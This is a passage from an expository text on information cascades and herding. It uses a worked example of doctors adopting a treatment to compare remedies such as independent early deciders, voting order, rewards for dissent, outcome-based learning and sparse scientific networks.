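A researcher can estimate how many people act against their private signals without recording those signals. Suppose a treatment works and the profession is in a correct adoption cascade. If a health authority hides past choices from a random half of new doctors, about 30 percent of that half will get bad results and reject the treatment, while everyone in the other half will adopt it. Because the split was random, about 30 percent of the doctors who saw past choices must also have had bad results and adopted the treatment anyway.

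A strong desire to conform would produce the same difference, but publishing one bad result could distinguish conformity from a cascade. In a cascade, that one result would be enough to make doctors consult their own results again. If the next group then decided at the same time, about 30 percent would reject the treatment. Doctors who adopt the treatment mainly to fit in would have little reason to change.

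Even this test couldn't prove that learning had stopped completely. If 300 doctors see their colleagues' choices and none rejects the treatment, the true rejection rate could still be as high as 1 percent. Researchers can use field data to show that people set aside their own evidence to follow others, and to estimate how many do, but not to distinguish a cascade from a herd in which a doctor with very strong contrary evidence would still occasionally dissent.

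## Ways to keep private information in circulation

If a health authority hid past choices from half of all new doctors, it could test for a cascade, and later doctors could also learn from that half, whose choices would reveal their own results. But the doctors who decided without seeing past choices would be right only 70 percent of the time, compared with 84.5 percent if they had copied. Most remedies for cascades likewise require someone to act, speak or investigate in a way that is worse for her now so that others can learn.

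### Letting the first few decide alone

*Optimizing Information in the Herd* (Sgroi, 2000) evaluates a policy of making some people decide early. For example, the first k doctors might choose without seeing one another's choices. Everyone would then see all k choices, and the remaining doctors would decide in turn as usual.

Each early choice reveals one result. If the numbers of good and bad results differ by two or more when the line resumes, a cascade starts at once. If they differ by one, the next doctor is in Bob's position and follows her own result. When the treatment works, the probability of ending in a correct cascade is 0.953 if good results lead by one and 0.591 if they trail by one.

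With three independent doctors, good results lead by three with probability 0.343, lead by one with probability 0.441 and trail by one with probability 0.189. The chance of a correct cascade is therefore

0.343 + 0.441 × 0.953 + 0.189 × 0.591 = 0.875

| Doctors who decide alone | Chance of a correct cascade | Extra correct choices in a line of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.845 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 30 |
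| 11 | 0.949 | 102 |
| 39 | 0.997 | 141 |

With k = 1 nothing changes, because Ann never sees anyone else's choice. With k = 11, the third to eleventh doctors lose the chance to copy. Together they make about 1.1 fewer correct choices, but the whole line makes 102 more. For a thousand doctors the best k is 39, though anything from the mid-thirties to the low forties does almost as well.

The first doctors would still prefer to see what others chose, so someone has to prevent them from doing so. Sgroi suggested that firms' promotional activity may be an attempt to overcome the herd problem and raise sales. The maker of a treatment that works has a reason to pay for independent early decisions, since having eleven doctors decide independently raises the chance of an adoption cascade from 0.845 to 0.949. For a useless treatment, the chance falls from 0.155 to 0.051.

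Bikhchandani and colleagues call people who decide without seeing others' choices "sacrificial lambs", and point out that a fee for looking at past choices can create them. Suppose the fee is 0.1, where a correct choice is worth 1. The first four doctors don't find looking worth the fee, the fifth does, and late doctors are right 87.5 percent of the time. But if the fee uses up something, such as time, late doctors are left with 0.775 each, less than the 0.845 they would have had if looking were free. In this example the fee helps only if it is money that goes back to the profession.

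Secrecy can also restore the incentive to investigate. When a trial costs 0.1 and Bob can see Ann's choice, he copies her, and the profession is right 70 percent of the time. If the first eleven doctors can't see one another's choices, each runs her own trial. Later doctors copy the majority and are right 92 percent of the time. *Crowd Learning without Herding* studies a planner who decides how much each person sees of earlier choices when signals have to be bought. This is difficult because people understand the policy. If the planner stays silent until the evidence is clear, someone who hears nothing can infer that it isn't clear yet.

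A fixed group of early deciders still leaves some chance of a permanent mistake. *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2011) examines networks in which each person sees a random set of predecessors. When signals are bounded, society always fails to learn the truth if everyone sees all past choices. It also fails in most of these random networks, but it can succeed in some. For example, it can succeed when a few doctors at every stage happen to see nobody, because their choices keep providing evidence however long a herd has lasted. The doctors who follow their own results in the model of Peres and colleagues have the same effect.

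A profession that faces many related questions may need fewer such people. In *Social Learning of Ranking*, people compare pairs of items, and each pair can end in a wrong herd. Someone who combines the herds' choices across all pairs can still produce a shortlist that very probably contains the best items. Without intervention, the shortlist must grow with the logarithm of the number of items. Adding a very small number of "stubborn" people, who report only their own signals, can keep the list at a fixed length.

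### Who speaks first

According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in order from least to most senior. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that some modern courts, including those of the US Navy, use similar voting orders.

Suppose a senior judge is right 80 percent of the time on her own and four junior judges are each right 70 percent of the time. Each votes for the verdict she thinks is more likely correct. If the senior judge votes first, the others copy her, and the court is right 80 percent of the time. If the juniors vote first, the first two reveal their own views, and the senior judge's view matters only if the juniors split evenly. The court is then right 83.7 percent of the time.

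Voting in this order protects the court from the senior judge's influence but not from that of the first two juniors. If those two agree, the third is in Carol's position. If the judges instead wrote down their votes before anybody spoke, the court's accuracy under majority rule would rise to 86.3 percent. The judges would sacrifice unusually little by doing this because they produce one verdict together, so a junior judge who votes against her colleagues doesn't end up with a worse decision of her own.

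### Paying for dissent

In Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021), a planner who also counts the welfare of those who come later would have people give more weight to their own signals and dissent on weaker evidence than self-interest requires. Brandl and colleagues explain that payments can bring this about if they depend on the public belief, the person's own choice and her successor's choice.

A simpler scheme pays people only for going against the crowd. After two adoptions and a bad result of her own, Carol puts the treatment's chance of working at 0.7, so a reward for rejecting it must exceed 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to change her choice. After a good result, it would have to exceed 0.854. Any reward between these two amounts makes her follow her own result. The smallest such reward costs 0.145 on average, which equals the accuracy she gives up.

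If Carol adopts despite the offer, the public belief rises to 0.927, and the reward for Dan has to exceed 0.69. If Dan adopts too, the reward for the next person has to exceed 0.85.

Brandl and colleagues studied such rewards for unbounded signals. They found that when strong signals are so rare that the expected total number of wrong choices would otherwise be infinite (an exponent α of at least 1), no planner with a finite budget can make it finite. Changing what people see doesn't help enough either, because people mostly ignore their own signals when given precise information about the past and make more mistakes when given vague information.

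However, the planner needs the budget mainly to make offers, and may pay very little. The unbounded scores in the doctors' example have α = 1. Let r be the odds that the treatment works after a run of adoptions, and suppose the reward for rejecting it is

(√r − 1) / (√r + 1)

At a public belief of 0.99, this is about 0.82. Each adoption now raises the odds by 2√r instead of 2, because the doctor turned down a large reward to make it. The chance that the first n doctors all adopt a useless treatment falls at least as fast as 1/n², instead of 1/n, so its sum over all n is finite. If the treatment works, rejections soon become so rare that the expected payments add up to less than 0.3 during the opening run of adoptions, even if that run never ends. Brandl and colleagues prove that the planner can make the total payment arbitrarily small. But the offers approach the full value of a correct choice,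 and the planner must be able to honour them forever.

Subsidies may also help where people have given up on something worthwhile. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (Ravichandran, 2026) models "pessimism traps", in which people settle for less ambitious goals because their predecessors did. It also develops financial interventions meant to move whole communities out of these traps permanently.

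### Underrating other people

People who naturally trust themselves too much don't need to be paid to dissent. Bernardo and Welch (2001) added some overconfident people to a cascade model and found, mostly by numerical calculation, that moderate overconfidence benefits society. In *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023) proved a related result about condescension, their term for interpreting one's own signals correctly but underestimating the quality of everyone else's.

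The same exponent α describes the signals here, and a higher α means that very strong signals are rarer. People believe the exponent is β, which is larger than α if they are condescending. When β differs from α, the expected number of mistakes is finite if and only if α < β < α + 1. If β is at least α + 1, people keep switching between the two actions forever. If β is smaller than α, a wrong herd can last forever, even though signals are unbounded.

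For the doctors' unbounded scores, α = 1, and one score in a hundred is below 0.01. Under a typical distribution with β = 1.5, doctors would think their colleagues get such a score only about once in 600 times, an underestimate mild enough to help. With β = 2, they would think it happens about once in 3,400 times, which is too extreme.

The boundaries depend on how quickly the chance of dissent falls as a herd grows. After n adoptions, doctors' odds in favour of the treatment are roughly proportional to n^(1/β). The chance that the next doctor rejects it is roughly proportional to n^(−α/β) if the treatment is useless and n^(−(α+1)/β) if it works. With α = 1 and β = 1.5, these are n^(−2/3) and n^(−4/3). The chances of rejecting a useless treatment then have an infinite sum, so somebody is certain to break a wrong herd, while the chances of rejecting a working one have a finite sum, so a correct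 herd can survive. With β = 2, the chance of rejecting a working treatment falls only like 1/n, which has an infinite sum, so correct herds keep breaking too. With β = 0.5, even the chances of rejecting a useless treatment have a finite sum, so a wrong herd can survive.

Each condescending doctor unknowingly makes worse choices than she would if she judged her colleagues correctly. The result also gives little guidance on how much condescension is best in a group of ordinary size, since it depends only on beliefs about extremely strong signals. Participants in the urn experiments did give their own signals too much weight, which can help a group learn.

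Discouraging copying may not always be the right policy for a profession. In Antić and Pei's model, where doctors see only the last few choices, copying can make a run of adoptions more informative. If doctors see only one earlier choice, copying makes no difference.

### Reporting more than a verdict

All these remedies make choices more informative by making some of them worse. A profession can avoid this by giving doctors another way to share what they know, such as the public register, exact probabilities or separately reported impressions. Sharing information this way matters even more when people choose repeatedly, because no rule for making choices can overcome the limit Brandl found on how fast the slowest learner can learn.

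Reporting and reading still take effort, and even a small obstacle can bring cascades back. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider people who can pay a small fee to ask a predecessor for the reasons behind her choice. As those reasons come to reflect more evidence, asking eventually stops being worth the fee, so people copy the choice without asking and nobody learns anything further. Consulting a register should therefore be at least as easy as following a colleague's example.

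### When outcomes fail to correct a group

Doctors could also watch what happens to one another's patients. This adds new evidence after each choice, but it can still fail to expose a wrong consensus if people don't know which choices led to the outcomes they see.

Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026), in *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, studied people who see earlier outcomes but not earlier choices. Suppose a patient recovers with probability 0.8 if her doctor picks the better treatment and 0.4 otherwise. As long as the public belief is between 0.3 and 0.7, every doctor follows her own result and is right 70 percent of the time. The recovery rate is therefore

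0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

whichever treatment is better. A million recoveries would teach the profession nothing. If the doctors could also see who had received which treatment, they would soon notice that one group recovered twice as often.

Danenberg and Wolitzky call this *match confounding*, because the outcome depends on whether the action matches the state. This is the reverse of a cascade, because learning stops while people still use their own signals. If all the doctors had adopted the new treatment regardless of their results, a recovery rate of 80 or 40 percent would have shown whether it was better.

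In *oppositional confounding*, the state and people's response to it push the outcome in opposite directions. Suppose parents vaccinate their children only if they think a disease is highly infectious. Unvaccinated children fall ill with probability 0.5 if it is and 0.3 if it isn't. For vaccinated children, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.05. If parents' private information is right about 82 percent of the time, about 25 percent of children fall ill in either case, because more vaccination offsets the greater danger. If the information is right only 70 percent of the time, 29 percent fall ill when the disease is highly infectious and 22.5 percent when it isn't, so people can learn about the disease from the illness rate.

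Under both kinds of confounding, Danenberg and Wolitzky found that learning fails for a range of starting beliefs when private signals are precise enough. When signals vary continuously and are weak enough, learning succeeds from almost every starting belief. People with weak signals mostly follow the public evidence, so others can predict their choices and interpret the outcomes. Sacrificial lambs, by contrast, help because they lack public evidence, so their choices reveal their private signals. The remedy a group needs therefore depends on whether it sees choices or outcomes.

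**Seeing both choices and outcomes.** Even complete records don't guarantee learning, because nobody sees the outcome of an option that nobody tries. Suppose treatment A cures either 80 or 40 percent of patients, and treatment B either 90 or 10 percent, with all combinations equally likely. A clinic that uses a treatment finds out its true rate and publishes it. The first clinic tries A, which has the higher average. If A cures 80 percent, no later clinic will try B, whose average is 50 percent, although there is an even chance that B is better. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a similar model by Cao, Han and Hirshleifer, and another in which more accurate reviews increase the chance of a wrong cascade because a good early review deters people from trying the alternative.

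People who make several decisions have more reason to experiment, since they can use what they learn. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) finds that groups may still settle on a worse option when each person makes only a few decisions.

### Telling people less

A health agency that collects all outcomes could get someone to try treatment B by withholding some of the results. *Implementing the Wisdom of the Crowd* points out that always giving the most accurate current recommendation leads to too little exploration in the long run.

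Suppose the agency keeps the first clinic's finding secret. It recommends B to the second clinic whenever A turned out to cure 40 percent, and also one time in three when A turned out to cure 80 percent. A clinic that receives this recommendation can work out A's expected cure rate:

(0.4 + ⅓ × 0.8) / (1 + ⅓) = 0.5

This equals B's average, so the second clinic has no reason to refuse the recommendation. When A is good, the clinic's patients lose 0.3 on average. But half the time the agency discovers that B is better, and every later clinic gains 0.1. After six later clinics, the expected gains equal the loss. If the agency recommended B more often than this, the second clinic would do better to ignore the recommendation.

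Slower learning can also keep people exploring without deception. In *Balanced Social Learning* (2026), people have different tastes and learn about competing options from reviews. If each review changes the public belief only slightly, differences in taste keep some people choosing each option, so people don't all abandon a good option after a few bad reviews. Only some kinds of noise in the reviews have this effect. With only one product to learn about, faster learning is always better.

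**Sparse networks of scientists.** In papers from 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied communities in which scientists share results with only a few colleagues. In the basic model, scientists choose between an established method and a new one whose success rate is uncertain. Each uses the method she thinks is better, shares her results with her neighbours in the network, and updates her beliefs based on the results she sees. She infers nothing from other scientists' choice of method. A scientist who gives up on the new method produces no further evidence about it, so if everyone gives up, the community never finds out whether it was better.

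The mechanism is easiest to see with two extreme networks. Suppose five doctors know that the old treatment cures half of all patients and that the new one cures either 60 or 40 percent. The doctors start out 75 percent confident that the new treatment is better, and they abandon it once its failures outnumber its successes by three.

If five doctors treat patients one at a time and share every result, they all stop using the new treatment together. When the new treatment is better, this happens with probability (2/3)³, or about 30 percent. If they work separately, each has the same chance of giving up, but the chance that all five do is only about 0.2 percent. A doctor who persists can persuade the others by publishing her results once she has a long record. However, doctors who work separately take longer to expose a bad treatment. If the new treatment is worse, they give it to an average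 of 75 patients before stopping, compared with 15 when they share every result.

In Zollman's simulations, communities arranged in a circle, where each scientist sees only two neighbours' results, found the better method more reliably but more slowly than communities where everyone saw all the results. Zollman attributed the benefit to temporary diversity, which keeps both methods in use until there is enough evidence to choose well. Scientists who start with strong and differing opinions can have the same effect in a dense network. Strong opinions in a sparse network, however, may delay agreement for a very long time.

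Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) replied that sparse networks have an advantage only for a limited range of parameters. The advantage appears when the problem is hard because the methods are nearly equal, each scientist collects little data per round, and the community is small. Otherwise dense networks are faster and about as reliable.

Larger samples have this effect in the doctors' example. If each of the five doctors treats 20 patients with the new treatment before reporting, they share 100 results at a time, and the chance that they wrongly abandon a better treatment falls from 30 percent to about 1 percent. This leaves little for a sparse network to improve, so a community that can run larger studies has less reason to restrict communication. Without larger studies, deciding whether to restrict it requires judging how close the two treatments are likely to be before knowing which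 is better.
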